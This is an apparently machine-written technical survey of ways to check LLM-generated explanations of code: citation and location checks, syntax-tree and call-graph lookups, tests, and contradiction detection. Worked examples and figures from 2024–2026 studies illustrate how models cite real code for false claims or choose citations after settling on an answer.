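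DeepSeek-V3.2 fixed the bug in 89.1% of attempts when given explanations from the top quarter for overall quality, compared with 50.0% with no explanation and 34.1% with explanations from the bottom quarter. Harder bugs probably had worse explanations, which would exaggerate the effect of quality.

In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers* (Ding, Facciani and colleagues, 2025), 303 people asked a chatbot any questions they liked and rated their trust in each answer. Some answers had no citations, and others had one or five links, which were either relevant or taken at random from other people's questions. Even random citations increased trust, though less than relevant ones did, and five links increased it no more than one did. Participants checked the links for only 193 of the 1,976 answers that had them.

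Programmers reading about code may be more careful than this. But a replaced line is harder to recognize as useless than a random link. Anyone who followed one of Ding and colleagues' random links would have seen at once that it was irrelevant to the question. If an explanation says that expired tokens raise an error and cites line 17 of `session.py`, a reader who opens that line will find the words "session token has expired" and has to notice that the code only logs a warning.

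## Can a program test the claim as well as the location?

A program can test some claims. For example, it can test "`is_valid` returns False for an expired token" by calling the function with an expired token and checking the result. It can't test "The session code is well organised", because there is nothing to look up or run. Claims about names, definitions, calls and branches fall between these two. The table lists five tests from weakest to strongest, with their results for the claim that expired tokens are rejected, which cites lines 16–17 of `auth/session.py`.

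| What the program tests | Tool | A claim it can settle | "Expired tokens are rejected" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do the claim's names occur in the cited lines? | text search | none by itself | passes |
| Do the lines define the function? | syntax tree | "`is_valid` starts on line 12" | – |
| Does one function call another? | call graph | "`is_valid` calls `log.warning`" | – |
| Does a branch return a certain value? | control-flow analysis | "an unknown token gives False" | fails |
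| Does the function behave as stated? | unit test | "an expired token gives False" | fails |

Someone has to turn the sentence into a test first, and a mistake there can make a false claim pass.

### Names

The name test passes the false claim because the log message in line 17 contains both "token" and "expired". Requiring the word "rejected" as well wouldn't help, since code seldom contains the verbs people use to describe it.

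A better check searches the cited lines only for names from the code, which explanations often set in a special font. But if a claim mentions `is_valid` and cites lines 16–17, and the name is on line 12, the check raises a false alarm. The program should search the whole function around the cited lines.

Text search also matches a name that appears only in a comment. If line 13 ended with `# TODO: call verify_signature`, a claim that the function calls `verify_signature` would pass. Searching a *syntax tree*, which represents code as nested functions, statements and expressions, avoids this. Python's standard tree leaves out comments and keeps quoted text separate from names.

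The easiest errors to catch are names that don't exist anywhere in the project. *Identifying Inaccurate Descriptions in LLM-generated Code Comments via Test Execution* (Kang, Milliken and Yoo, 2024) describes a comment that GPT-3.5 wrote for a Java method, `getOptions`. According to the comment, the method returns all options added with `addOption`, but the relevant classes have no `addOption`, which a lookup would have shown.

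Khati, Rodriguez-Cardenas and colleagues (2026) tested such lookups on generated code instead of explanations in *Detecting and Correcting Hallucinations in LLM-Generated Code via Deterministic AST Analysis*. Their program extracts every function call from the syntax tree of a Python snippet, imports the library, lists the functions it offers, and flags calls like `pd.read_exel` that aren't on the list. It caught 141 of 161 faulty snippets and raised no false alarms on 39 sound ones. With so few sound snippets, the true rate of false alarms could be as high as about 9%. The researchers also chose the faulty snippets to match the kinds of error the program targets, so it may catch a smaller share in practice.

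The program can replace an invented name with the most similar real one, but that name may be the wrong one, just as the nearest real line may be the wrong replacement for a generated line. In one case, the program changed `np.arrya` to `np.array` where the task called for `np.mean`.

A name can also be real but belong to something else. *Hallucination Inspector* (Tileria, Pârțachi and colleagues, 2026) gives an Android example in which a model called `setStreamType` on an object that has no such method, although another class does. The program checks a chain of calls from left to right. It determines the type of the first object, checks that this type has the method, and continues with the type that the method returns. On code from two open models, it found 73% and 90% of the cases with invented names and raised no false alarms. GPT-5 mini, used as a judge, found 67% and 56%, and between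 a third and a half of its flags were wrong. The program mainly missed wrong parameter types and invented methods that shared a name with a real one but took different parameters.

Python is harder to check this way because the type of a value may depend on the data. Miranda-Pena, Reeson and colleagues found in *An Empirical Analysis of Static Analysis Methods for Detection and Mitigation* (2026) that checking tools caught between 14% and 85% of invented library features, depending on the tool, model and set of tasks. After examining 600 cases by hand, they estimated that such tools could catch at most 48.5% to 77%. The measured 85% exceeds this limit because the tools sometimes flagged a faulty snippet for the wrong reason.

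### Numbered requirements

Lookup also works for references that point from code to a document. Panda (2026), in *Citation Discipline in Spec-Driven Development*, had models write Python programs from a numbered list of requirements. Under one condition, every non-trivial line had to cite the requirement it served in a comment, such as `# [REQ-003.1.2]`. A program then computes

$$\text{orphans} = \text{numbers cited in the code} \setminus \text{numbers in the specification},$$

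and reports whatever is left, because those numbers refer to requirements that don't exist.

To measure detection, Panda planted three kinds of unrequested code in finished programs: extra functions, imports such as `logging`, and decorators (markers that modify a function) such as `@lru_cache`. None of it broke the programs' functional tests. The planted lines were meant to cite numbers beginning with REQ-099, REQ-098 and REQ-097, which appear in no specification.

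The check caught 86.4% of the planted errors in programs by Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 88.0% in programs by GLM-5-turbo, with no false alarms in 210 checks. A line that cites an invented number always fails this check, so the rates mostly measure the share of planted errors that cited a number. Panda attributes the misses to planted lines without a citation and recommends checking for uncited lines too. The conditions without citations all scored 0% because their code contained no numbers to look up.

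If a model adds an unrequested function, it may well label the function with a real requirement number, and the check would accept the label. Nobody has measured how often this happens.

Requiring citations also made the programs less consistent. Panda gave each task to the same model in three separate sessions and scored the similarity of the resulting programs from 0 to 1. Claude averaged 0.535 with citations and 0.745 without, and GLM averaged 0.510 with and 0.644 without. Panda attributes the drop to the choice of where to put each citation, for instance once above a long condition or on each of its lines. But the citations were comments, and Panda removed all comments before comparing the programs, so their placement can't have lowered the scores directly. The requirement might still change the code itself, perhaps by leading a model to split a condition so that it can label each part.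 For GLM, the difference was largest on easy tasks and not statistically significant on hard ones.

In Panda's system, citations point from code to requirements rather than from an explanation to code. The check is equivalent to a location check because it tests whether the cited requirement exists, not whether the code fulfils it. It is better at catching invented citations than a line-number check, since an invented requirement number is usually missing from the specification, while an invented line number often falls inside the file.

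### Definitions, calls and branches

A program can test whether cited lines define a function by finding the definition in the syntax tree and comparing its first and last lines with the citation. The definition of `is_valid` runs from line 12 to line 18. The test can be wrong if a file defines the same name twice. Python normally uses the later definition, so the program might confirm a citation to an earlier version that the application never calls.

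A *call graph* records which functions call which others. It can confirm that `is_valid` calls `log.warning`, because line 17 names the method. It may miss a call whose target is chosen while the program runs. Suppose line 17 were

```
getattr(log, level)("session token has expired")
```

The method's name is now in the variable `level`, so a graph built from the source alone may not include `warning`. If it doesn't, a correct claim about the call would raise a false alarm. The graph can also include calls that never happen, such as one inside an `if` whose condition is never true.

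*Control-flow analysis* follows the possible routes through a function. Leaving aside errors that stop the function early, `is_valid` has three:

- With no record, it runs lines 13, 14 and 15 and returns False.
- With a current record, it runs lines 13, 14, 16 and 18 and returns True.
- With an expired record, it runs lines 13, 14, 16, 17 and 18 and returns True.

The third route refutes the claim without running any code. But someone has to define "expired" for the program as `record.expires_at < now()` and "rejected" as returning False.

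This approach can fail when the answer depends on another function. *CASCADE* (Kiecker, Sparka and colleagues, 2026) describes the method `startsWithAny` in Apache Commons Lang, a Java library, whose documentation wrongly said that it ignores case. The method's own branches show only that it returns true when `startsWith` does. The comparison happens several calls deeper, so an analysis limited to the method's own code can't settle the claim. When asked whether there was an inconsistency, GPT-4.1 mini usually answered no. Running the method on "HELLO World!" and "hell" settles the question, because it returns false where the documentation implies true.

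### Running the code

If `sessions` is an ordinary Python dictionary, a test of the claim about expired tokens could look like this:

```
def test_expired_token():
    sessions["abc"] = Record(expires_at=now() - ONE_HOUR)
    assert is_valid("abc") is False
```

The test stores a record that expired an hour ago and requires `is_valid` to return False. The function returns True, so the test fails. This one counterexample refutes the claim because the claim is about all expired tokens. A pass would have been weaker evidence, since it would have covered only one token.

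The test would fail in the same way if the model had cited line 13 or nothing, so a checker still needs the location tests. The checker can also record which lines ran. For example, line 15 never runs for an expired token, so the checker should warn about a citation to that line.

A small mistake in the test can reverse the result. If the test doesn't store the record, `sessions.get` returns None and `is_valid` returns False because it finds no record for the token. The test then passes and appears to confirm the false claim. A second test with the same setup but an unexpired token can reveal the mistake, because `is_valid` should return True but returns False when the record is missing.

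### Translating a sentence into a test

*Teaching Code LLMs to Reason with Intermediate Formal Specifications* (2026) uses the example "the list should be sorted before merging". A program can't run this sentence, but it can run an assertion that checks that the list is sorted just before the merge. If a model writes the assertion, the test may be deterministic, but what it checks depends on what the model wrote.

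Kang and colleagues had GPT-3.5 write tests for 141 of its own comments on Java methods. The model restated each comment as conditions of the form "when this happens, then the method does that", and then wrote three tests for each condition. It received the method's name and parameters but not its body, so that the tests would follow the comment instead of the code. One comment said that a method returns null for an unknown column, but the test showed that the method throws an exception.

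The results were modest. Given a random accurate comment and a random inaccurate one, the test results rank them correctly about 67% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. At one threshold, the method would have removed 46% of the inaccurate comments but also 28% of the accurate ones. These figures exclude comments that were wrong about something other than behaviour, such as the developer's intention. Current models probably write much better tests than GPT-3.5.

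When a test fails, either the claim or the test may be wrong. Kiecker and colleagues' system, CASCADE, tries to separate the two cases with a second check. A model writes tests from a method's documentation, and CASCADE runs them on the real code. If any test fails, the model writes a new version of the method from the same documentation, and CASCADE runs the same tests on that version. It reports an inconsistency only if at least one test fails on the real code but passes on the new version, and no test does the reverse. CASCADE found 13 previously unknown inconsistencies in real projects, and developers have since fixed 10 of them.

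For the claim about expired tokens, a new `is_valid` written from the claim would presumably return False and pass the test that the real function failed. But the second check can only prevent false alarms. If the test never stores the record, it passes on the real code, and CASCADE stops without reporting anything.

Database-style searches of code have a similar problem, because a well-formed query can return nothing when it mistranslates the question. In *Generating Complex Code Analyzers from Natural Language Questions* (2026), a model translates questions into queries in CodeQL, a language for searching programs. One query was meant to find arrays compared with the wrong method, but it covered only `int[]` arrays and missed every example in its test case. Such an empty result would seem to confirm a claim that a project never makes this mistake. The system therefore has the model write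 small test cases before the query, and these improved its results more than any other component did.

A mathematical proof doesn't prevent translation errors either. *claimcheck* (Amster, Baker and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a program that should sort a list. If the formal specification requires only that the output be in increasing order, a program that always returns an empty list meets it. The benchmark includes 182 pairs in which the English description doesn't match the specification, written in the language Dafny. The Dafny verifier accepts the code in every pair because it checks the code only against the specification.

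Amster and colleagues propose having one model translate the specification back into English without seeing the original sentence. A second model then compares the two English texts. In one case, the original sentence described a function that removes the first element of an array, but the back-translation described one that removes the last element, which exposed the mistake.

Each method's score was the average of the share of faithful translations it accepted and the share of faulty ones it rejected. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored between 79.6% and 84.0% across four formal languages when it saw the sentence and the specification together. The two-step method scored between 87.9% and 93.1%, though extra instructions in the prompt accounted for part of the gain. The two-step method could also help with ordinary tests. A model that saw only the test without a stored record might describe it as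 "an unknown token is rejected", which clearly differs from the claim about expired tokens.

### Looking for contradictions

Some claims are hard to turn into a test, such as an explanation of why a bug occurs. Nguyen Tung, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Incorrect LLM Explanations for Automated Program Repair*, check instead whether a model contradicts itself when the program changes. Their method, MetaReJ, examines explanations that accompany bug fixes. It has six steps:

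1. A program rewrites the faulty function with 40 rules that preserve its behaviour and 20 that alter it. In `is_valid`, it could turn `record.expires_at < now()` into `now() > record.expires_at`, which means the same, or change the operator to `<=`, which doesn't.
2. It compiles and tests each version. A version that should behave the same must fail the same tests as the original, and an altered one must fail different tests.
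3. It groups similar versions and selects five of each kind.
4. The model under test explains how to fix each selected version, with its original fix in the prompt.
5. The same model answers yes, no or not sure when asked whether each new explanation applies to the original function.
6. A program counts the unexpected answers.

Steps 4 and 5 need 20 model calls for each explanation. The other steps follow fixed rules, except that the selection in step 3 uses a small model to measure similarity and then picks at random within each group. The expected answer is yes for a version with the same behaviour and no for an altered one. The score is

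$$\frac{\text{unexpected answers} + 0.5 \times \text{"not sure" answers}}{10},$$

and MetaReJ rejects the original explanation if it exceeds 0.5.

Nguyen Tung and colleagues tested this on 1,756 explanations from three repair systems, of which human reviewers had judged 69.3% incorrect. On average, 92% of the explanations that MetaReJ rejected were incorrect, and it caught 64% of the incorrect ones. The 92% is less impressive than it looks because incorrect explanations were so common. For ThinkRepair, rejecting every explanation would have been right 87.5% of the time, compared with 96% for MetaReJ's rejections. For ReInFix, which had the lowest share of incorrect explanations (57.1%), MetaReJ missed half of the incorrect ones. All three systems used older models, either CodeLlama 13B or GPT-4o.

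The choice of versions also matters. When Nguyen Tung and colleagues replaced the grouping in step 3 with random selection, the correlation for ThinkRepair between MetaReJ's verdicts and the human labels fell from 0.34 to 0.04.

MetaReJ caught one wrong explanation from ThinkRepair, for a Java method that could return a missing value. The explanation identified returning the current text as the mistake, but the method only needed to check that the text existed. ThinkRepair gave the same reason for an equivalent version of the method, but then answered that this explanation did not apply to the original.

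The check fails when a model makes the same mistake every time. Another Java method, which generates random text, didn't check whether its list of allowed characters was missing or empty. ThinkRepair wrongly attributed the bug to the `&&` in `start == 0 && end == 0`. It gave the same explanation for an equivalent version and confirmed that this explanation applied to the original. For an altered version without that condition, it gave a different explanation and said that this one didn't apply to the original. Both answers were as expected, so MetaReJ accepted the wrong explanation. A model that consistently misreads `is_valid` in the same way could pass too, although a single call with an expired token would show that its claim is false.

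## Which faults in reasoning pass a citation check?

Most faults in reasoning pass a citation check, because the check mainly catches explanations that cite code that doesn't exist. Models more often misread code that does exist or overlook code that contradicts their claims. The clearest evidence comes from security, where researchers can compare the cause a model gives for a flaw with the known cause. Lu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) found in *Beyond True or False* that 30.3% of models' correct verdicts on whether code was vulnerable were based on wrong reasoning.

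### Right verdicts for wrong reasons

Lu and colleagues tested ten models, from GPT-3.5 to Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok-4, on the vulnerable and patched versions of code from 114 vulnerabilities in real projects. Each model received the code and related material, such as the functions that call it, then decided whether the code was vulnerable and named the root cause. The models answered under two prompts, one of which also named the type of weakness to look for, giving 4,560 answers in total.

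GPT-5 compared each stated cause with a reference account that experts had verified. It marked a cause as wrong for naming a different variable, check or path, for example, or for being too generic to connect to the code. Experts reviewed 400 of these decisions and found errors in 9% of the "wrong" marks and 1.5% of the "right" ones.

Of the models' 2,394 correct verdicts, 725 came with a wrong cause. This share was 34.6% under the basic prompt and 26.1% when the prompt named the type of weakness. Even Grok-4 gave a wrong cause for 39 of its 128 correct verdicts under the basic prompt. These totals include patched functions that a model correctly called safe, because the basic prompt produced 1,172 correct verdicts but only 1,140 answers about vulnerable code. The paper's scoring rules don't grade the reasons for calling a function safe, so the share of wrong causes may be higher among correctly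 detected flaws.

Somewhat newer models have the same problem. *DREA* (2026) let three models explore the whole repository and assessed their explanations only for flaws they had correctly detected. The explanations were wrong for 32.1% of these flaws with GPT-5.2, 45.8% with GLM-4.7 and 55.0% with DeepSeek-V3.2. When GPT-5.2 saw only the function, about 26% were wrong. Access to the repository helped it detect more flaws, but the extra ones were probably harder to explain. The grading was strict, since an explanation counted as wrong if it described a plausible flaw other than the documented one.

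### Blaming the wrong line

Lu and colleagues open with a C function, `get_conn_text`, that contains these two calls:

```
strncpy(addr_text, ...);
sprintf(addr, ...);
```

The flaw is in the call to `strncpy`, which copies text up to a given limit and can read past the end of the source if the source is shorter than the limit and has no end marker. Claude Sonnet 4.5 correctly called the function vulnerable but blamed `sprintf`, which writes text without checking how much room there is. The model described the use of `strncpy` as a partial protection and "good practice".

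If the explanation had cited both lines, it would have passed a location check, a context check and a text check. A model judge that compared each sentence with its cited line might also have accepted the main sentence, because `sprintf` does write without a bounds check. The explanation wrongly treats this as the cause of the flaw, an error that can't be detected from the `sprintf` line alone. A developer who trusted the explanation would probably change `sprintf` and leave the bug in place.

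An outdated comment can lead a model to cite real code for a false claim. *Correct Verdicts, Flawed Reasoning* (Hu, Ahir and colleagues, 2026) describes a function that takes an entry out of a cache and later frees its memory. The comment beside one call suggests that the call removes the entry itself, but the call only removes the entry's key from an index. A model concluded that this call frees the entry and that the next line therefore uses freed memory. The function does use freed memory, but several lines later, after the actual call to `free`. The model's verdict was right and the code it cited existed, but its reasoning was wrong. A model judge read the same comment and missed the mistake.

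### Twelve types of error

Lu and colleagues derived 12 types of error from the 400 answers that the experts reviewed. The table illustrates each type with a false or useless statement about `is_valid`, the function in `auth/session.py` that logs a warning for an expired token and then accepts it. The examples and the last three columns are inferences from the paper's definitions, since Lu and colleagues didn't test any of these checks. "Text" includes searching the code for names that the explanation mentions, and "program analysis" includes running the code.

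| Error | Example | Location | Text | Program analysis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Looking at the wrong code | Asked about expiry, the model explains how line 13 finds the record | no | no | rarely |
| Misread data flow | "The browser supplies `expires_at`" | no | no | often |
| Misread control flow | "The function stops after line 17" | no | no | often |
| Misread logic within a function | "Line 16 is true for tokens that are still current" | no | no | often |
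| Misread logic across functions | "`log.warning` ends the session" | no | no | sometimes |
| Ignored counter-evidence | "An unknown token crashes line 16", despite lines 14–15 | no | no | sometimes |
| Wrong cause | "Expired tokens get in because line 17 logs a warning instead of an error" | no | no | sometimes |
| False premise | "`sessions` deletes expired records by itself" | no | no | rarely |
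| Contradiction | "Expired tokens get True", then "expired tokens get False" | no | no | sometimes |
| Invention | "`is_valid` calls `check_expiry`" | sometimes | yes | yes |
| Far-fetched conclusion | "The warning lets an attacker take over the server" | no | no | rarely |
| Padding | "Applications should always check tokens" | no | no | no |

A location check helps with only one of the 12 types, and only when the model invents a file or line as well as a name. Program analysis can do more, but someone first has to turn the claim into a correct test. For the claim about the warning, the checking program could change `warning` to `error` and call the function again with an expired token. The function would still return True, so the log level isn't the cause.

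Invention is also one of the less common errors. GPT-5 sorted 2,846 faulty explanations into the 12 types, and its labels agreed substantially but not perfectly with the experts'. Misread code and faulty logic were the most common errors for all ten models. For example, DeepSeek-V3 ignored counter-evidence 109 times and Claude Sonnet 4 misread the logic within a function 66 times, while Grok-4 invented something 21 times. Errors often occurred together because a model that misread a branch then drew further conclusions from the misreading.

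Other evidence suggests that misreading is less common when the code is simple. Liu and Gao (2026), in *Trusting the Tool*, asked deepseek-chat to work out the output of short Python programs step by step, and checked 1,257 claims from its reasoning. None of the 337 claims about the structure of the program was wrong. The few errors concerned values in a particular run, such as the length of a string. When the same model audited 30 pairs of C and C++ functions for security flaws, its statements about individual pieces of code were still almost always right, and its errors were omissions and poor judgements. Lu and colleagues tested several older and smaller models on real projects, which may explain why they found so much misreading. If newer models make fewer false statements about single lines, programs that check those statements will find fewer errors and will still miss omissions.

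### Putting the reasoning into fixed fields

A program can check more of a model's reasoning if the model fills in a structured form instead of writing prose. Hu and colleagues had models fill in a form that listed the relevant pointers (variables that hold memory addresses), the operations that allocate, free or use memory, the order of those operations on each path through the function, and the verdict. Their system, VERA, then checked the form against the code and for internal consistency. Fixed rules make most of these checks, and a model judges the parts that depend on meaning.

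Hu and colleagues tested VERA by planting errors in forms filled in by Claude Sonnet 5. The ranges in the table cover five types of weakness.

| Planted error | Checked by | Share caught |
|---|---|---|
| A variable or operation is missing or invented | rules | 53–68% |
| A step refers to a route that the form doesn't define | rules | 100% |
| The evidence is in code that can never run | rules | 44–91% |
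| The form skips an operation on a variable it is following | rules | 59–71% |
| A step has the wrong effect or is in the wrong order | rules | 100% |
| The verdict contradicts the findings | mostly rules | 100% |
| A claim rests on something outside the code | GPT-4.1 | 20–47% |
| Two pointers to the same memory are treated as unrelated | GPT-4.1 | 17–33% |

The rules raised almost no false alarms. But the perfect scores are partly a result of the design, because some planted errors break exactly the rule the program tests. The model judge's results varied a lot. Mistral Large caught at least 90% of the outside assumptions and raised false alarms in up to 12% of cases.

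Even recent models often rely on outside assumptions. In an earlier review of ordinary prose explanations from GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 5 and two other models, experts found that 19–34% of answers relied on vague claims about functions the model hadn't seen or about a project's conventions. Sonnet 5 called one Linux kernel function safe because, it claimed, other code follows an accepted convention of always calling it with valid data. Even accurate citations of the function's own lines would not have shown how other code calls it.

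VERA examined forms from six models and found reasoning errors about as often in forms with correct verdicts as in forms with wrong ones. For example, 39% of the forms in each group misstated the effect or order of an operation. A correct verdict is therefore weak evidence that the reasoning is correct.

### Claims of absence

Suppose a model reads `is_valid` correctly and writes that "expired tokens get in, because nothing else checks expiry". Lines 16–18 of `auth/session.py` show that `is_valid` accepts an expired token, but no line shows that nothing else checks expiry.

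The two parts of the sentence need different kinds of evidence. If $S$ is the set of all lines in the snapshot and $P(\ell)$ means that line $\ell$ checks expiry, they have the forms

$$\exists\, \ell \in S:\ P(\ell) \qquad \text{(something checks expiry)}$$

$$\forall\, \ell \in S:\ \neg P(\ell) \qquad \text{(nothing checks expiry)}.$$

A single citation can prove that a check exists, and so disprove a claim that there is none. Proving absence means ruling out every other line. (In the example, $S$ leaves out `is_valid` itself, because the claim is about everything else.) A model asked for a citation will probably cite lines 16–18 again, or the place where it expected a check. Those lines exist, so the citation passes.

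A program can still search the snapshot for `expires_at` and list every match outside `session.py`. If it finds a comparison in another file, the claim may be false, and a person or model judge can read that line. If it finds nothing, the claim is only slightly more credible, because another check might use the name `valid_until`, or it might be in a database query, the web server's settings or a library outside the repository.

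A model that claims that something is absent from the code could cite its search instead of a line, giving the commit, the folders and the search terms. A program can rerun the search to confirm the result, and the reader can see what the search didn't cover.

Many security flaws consist of a missing protection, and models do particularly badly on these. *DREA* tested models on pairs of vulnerable and patched code, and counted a success only when a model judged both versions correctly. DeepSeek-V3.2 succeeded on about 70% of pairs in two categories where untrusted data reaches a dangerous operation, so there is a path to point to. For missing or faulty access control, the three models succeeded on between 0% and 20% of pairs. Some of these categories contain only a few pairs.

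Hu and colleagues found a similar problem with programs that fail to release a resource, such as an open file. To show that a function never releases it, a model has to follow every route out of the function, including routes that continue in code it wasn't given. The six models reported a leak in 75% of the functions that had one and 73% of those that didn't, so their reports were almost useless for telling the two apart. When the release was outside the code they were given, the models tended to treat it as nonexistent.

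Models can also be too ready to believe that a protection exists. Liu and Gao gave models notes that looked like analysis tool output. Some falsely stated that a missing check was present (false assurances), and others falsely stated that an existing check was missing (false alarms). Compared with true notes about the same operations, false assurances lowered the detection of real flaws by up to 19 percentage points. False alarms never significantly lowered accuracy, because the models often looked for the check and found it. Part of the reason for the difference may be that a model can refute a false alarm by finding one line, but has to establish that the check is absent to refute a false assurance.

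### Making each step name its premises

Lu and colleagues' own remedy, DAGVUL, makes the model write its reasoning as a *directed acyclic graph*, a set of steps joined by arrows that never lead back to an earlier step. It has four main rules:

- A starting step may only state a literal fact from the code.
- Every later step names the steps it depends on and the kind of analysis that connects them, such as following data or control flow.
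- A step can appear only after all the steps it depends on.
- Every chain that begins with a fact must reach a conclusion, either that there is a flaw or that the code is safe.

A program can test the order of the steps and whether each chain reaches a conclusion. This prevents circular arguments and conclusions with no stated basis. It doesn't ensure that the steps are true or that one follows from another. Here is a version of the false claim about `is_valid` in DAGVUL's style:

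```
Step 1  fact        line 16 tests whether the token has expired
Step 2  fact        line 17 runs if that test is true
Step 3  inference   line 17 rejects the token (Steps 1 and 2, control flow)
Step 4  conclusion  safe: expired tokens are rejected (Step 3)
```

Step 3 is false even though the two facts are correct, the steps are in order, and both chains reach the conclusion. The rules also don't require a step about line 18, which returns True. References such as "Step 3" point to the model's own text, so they need a location check even less than code citations do, and passing one proves less.

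The format does make the error easier to find. A reader who knows that a warning doesn't stop a function can reject Step 3 and see that Step 4 depends only on Step 3. A program could also test Step 3 with control-flow analysis, without interpreting the whole explanation.

Lu and colleagues trained two small models, each with 8 billion parameters, to reason in this way. The models first learned from about 8,000 examples. They then practised on 2,178 of the shorter examples and earned a reward

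$$R = \omega_1\,\delta_{\text{close}} + \omega_2\,\delta_{\text{final}}.$$

The first term depends on whether every chain reaches a conclusion, which a program checks. The second depends on whether the conclusion matches the known answer, which DeepSeek-R1 judges. The weights $\omega_1$ and $\omega_2$ set the terms' relative importance. Lu and colleagues left out one term at a time to see what each contributed. The table gives scores out of 100 on 114 pieces of code. A model scores higher if it finds and correctly explains more flaws and makes fewer false reports.

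| Training | Qwen3, basic prompt | Qwen3, weakness named | Llama 3.1 Nemo, basic prompt | Llama 3.1 Nemo, weakness named |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Examples only | 63.4 | 70.0 | 56.3 | 68.5 |
| Plus reward for structure | 59.7 | 71.8 | 59.0 | 71.2 |
| Plus reward for the right conclusion | 64.7 | 75.5 | 59.8 | 72.9 |
| Plus both rewards | 71.0 | 77.5 | 61.1 | 78.9 |

Rewarding structure alone raised three of the four scores by less than three points and lowered the fourth by almost four. Rewarding the right conclusion helped more, and rewarding both worked best. With only 114 pieces of code, one or two answers may account for a difference of a point or two.

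After the full training, 27% of Qwen3's answers and 32% of Llama's still had loose ends, so a program still has to check the structure of each answer. The format may matter less than access to the code. In an exploratory test with the basic prompt, the coding agents Claude Code and Codex scored 78.5 and 81.4 without this training, by looking up what they needed in the repository.

### Finding a citation after the answer

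All the errors so far concern what the explanation says. A citation can also be unfaithful if the model settled on its answer first and then looked for a line that fit. Wallat and colleagues call this *post-rationalization*. Experiments on post-rationalization use questions about ordinary documents, and there seem to be none on citations to lines of code.

In 2024, Wallat and colleagues tested whether a model chooses citations by matching words instead of using a passage's content. They had Command R+, a model designed to cite its sources, answer questions from five Wikipedia passages. Then they copied a few words from a cited statement, such as "Emperor penguin", to the end of a passage that contained nothing else about it, and asked again. If the model cited the altered passage for that statement, it had probably matched words. This happened in 12% of cases when they altered a random passage,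 57% when they altered a relevant passage that the model hadn't cited, and 55% when they altered one that it had cited for something else.

The last of these figures is hard to interpret, because a model that has already cited a passage may cite it again. Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, repeated the test on Qwen2.5-7B and added a control with no planted words. When they planted words in passages that the model had cited for another sentence, it cited those passages somewhere in its answer in 79–90% of cases. In the control, it cited them in 100% of cases, so the high rate came from how they had selected the passages.

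The control didn't change the result for passages the model hadn't cited before. The model moved its citation to the passage with the planted words for 9–15% of claims on three Wikipedia-based question sets, and for 2.9% on a set based on web pages. In one case, the model correctly named Heath Ledger as the actor who played the Joker and cited an article about him. After Khan and Bhuyan added four words of that answer to the plot summary of a Batman cartoon, the model gave the same answer but cited the summary instead. Three related models trained with rewards for correct answers cited no more faithfully.

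Some evidence from inside a model also suggests this. In *How Do LLMs Cite?*, van Dort and Heuss (2026) ran Llama 3.1 8B on the same question with a relevant and an irrelevant document, and copied parts of its internal activity from one run to the other. The decision to cite depended heavily on whether the document and the question mentioned the same thing, such as Uganda. When they amplified the parts involved by 20%, the model added more than 90% of the citations it had previously left out, and its answers hardly changed. So in this model, deciding to cite is at least partly separate from working out the answer.

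A model that cites code in this way would tend to cite lines that share words with its claim. For the claim "expired tokens are rejected", that would be line 17, which contains the message "session token has expired".

### Changing the cited text

Planting words shows how a model chooses a citation, but not where its answer came from. To find that out, an experimenter can change the cited text and ask the question again. If the answer changes with the text, the text influenced the answer.

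In *Cited but Unused*, Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026) replaced a number, usually a date, in every retrieved passage with a false one and asked the question again. A model that gave the false number had relied on the passages, and one that gave the original had relied on its memory. For example, when asked when the first iPhone came out, Qwen2.5-7B followed an edited passage and answered 1967.

Across six models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, 1.2% to 15.7% of answers came from memory. The four larger models attached a citation to 89–100% of these, about as often as to answers that came from the passages. So whether an answer has a citation doesn't show whether it came from memory.

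Abbas and colleagues also tried small models that judge whether a passage supports a statement, but these did no better than guessing at identifying answers the model gave from memory. They argue that such checks can't work, because a model answering from memory cites a passage that agrees with its answer. That argument holds for ordinary documents but doesn't explain their own result. None of the passages that Qwen2.5-7B cited for its 35 answers from memory contained the date it gave, but the passages for its other cited answers did 96.5% of the time. A search for the date would have caught all 35. In normal use, nobody has edited the passages, so memory and source usually agree and such a search would find nothing wrong.

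Larger changes to the date also made Qwen2.5-7B answer from memory more often. The rate was 4.6% when the false date was 2 to 5 years off and 16.3% when it was 120 to 200 years off. When the date is absurd, a model that answers from memory may have read the passage carefully and rejected it. Answers from Qwen2.5-14B, the largest model, often repeated the false date but added that the source seemed to be wrong.

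### Removing the cited text

Deleting the cited text is simpler than changing it. In *Why Neighborhoods Matter*, Terrenzi, von Zastrow and Ayvaz (2026) tested an agent that explores a network of facts much as a coding agent explores a repository. The agent visited about 12 entries per question and cited about two. It got 76% right on 25 questions that the underlying model couldn't answer from memory. Accuracy fell to 36% when the researchers removed the cited entries, but rose slightly to 84% when they removed the same number of random entries instead, so the drop wasn't just due to having less material.

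The cited entries clearly mattered, but 6 of the 19 originally correct answers stayed correct without them. Uncited entries also mattered. With only the entries it had cited, the agent was 68% accurate, and the accuracy of two versions with stricter citation rules fell from 80% to 28% and from 72% to 24%. These percentages are rough because there were so few questions.

A model can give the same answer after its source is removed without having answered from memory. Suppose the project's README states that expired tokens are rejected, and a test is named `test_expired_token_rejected`. A model reads both, along with `is_valid`, and makes the same claim. If an experimenter deletes lines 16–17, the README and the test remain. If the experimenter restores the lines and deletes the README, the lines and the test remain. The answer stays the same each time, so the model seems to have used none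 of them, although together they may be the whole reason for the claim.

To detect this, the experimenter has to remove several pieces at once. But $n$ pieces of evidence have $2^n$ possible combinations, so 10 pieces would need 1,024 runs. ContextCite instead tests a random sample of combinations and estimates the influence of each piece. Using 64 combinations per claim, Abbas and colleagues found that it ranked an answer from memory above one from the passages about 51% of the time, when guessing would give 50%.

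Altering the evidence avoids part of the problem, because the model has to choose between the old version and the new one. This works only if the experimenter alters every copy. Abbas and colleagues at first changed the text of the passages but not their titles, so a passage headed "2016 Summer Olympics" still revealed the year. After they corrected this, the rate at which Qwen2.5-7B answered from memory fell from 18.7% to 8.2%.

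### Testing faithfulness on code

In code, names, comments, tests and documentation often describe the same behaviour. In a related experiment that didn't involve citations, Lu and colleagues changed the appearance of 100 small test programs without changing what the programs did, for example by renaming variables or adding code that never runs. They left the lines that caused each flaw as they were. The models' average score for explaining the flaws fell from about 53 to 27 out of 100 under the basic prompt, and from about 62 to 48 when the prompt named the weakness. If the explanations had rested only on the lines that caused the flaws, the changes should have mattered less. The added code may also have distracted models that did read those lines.

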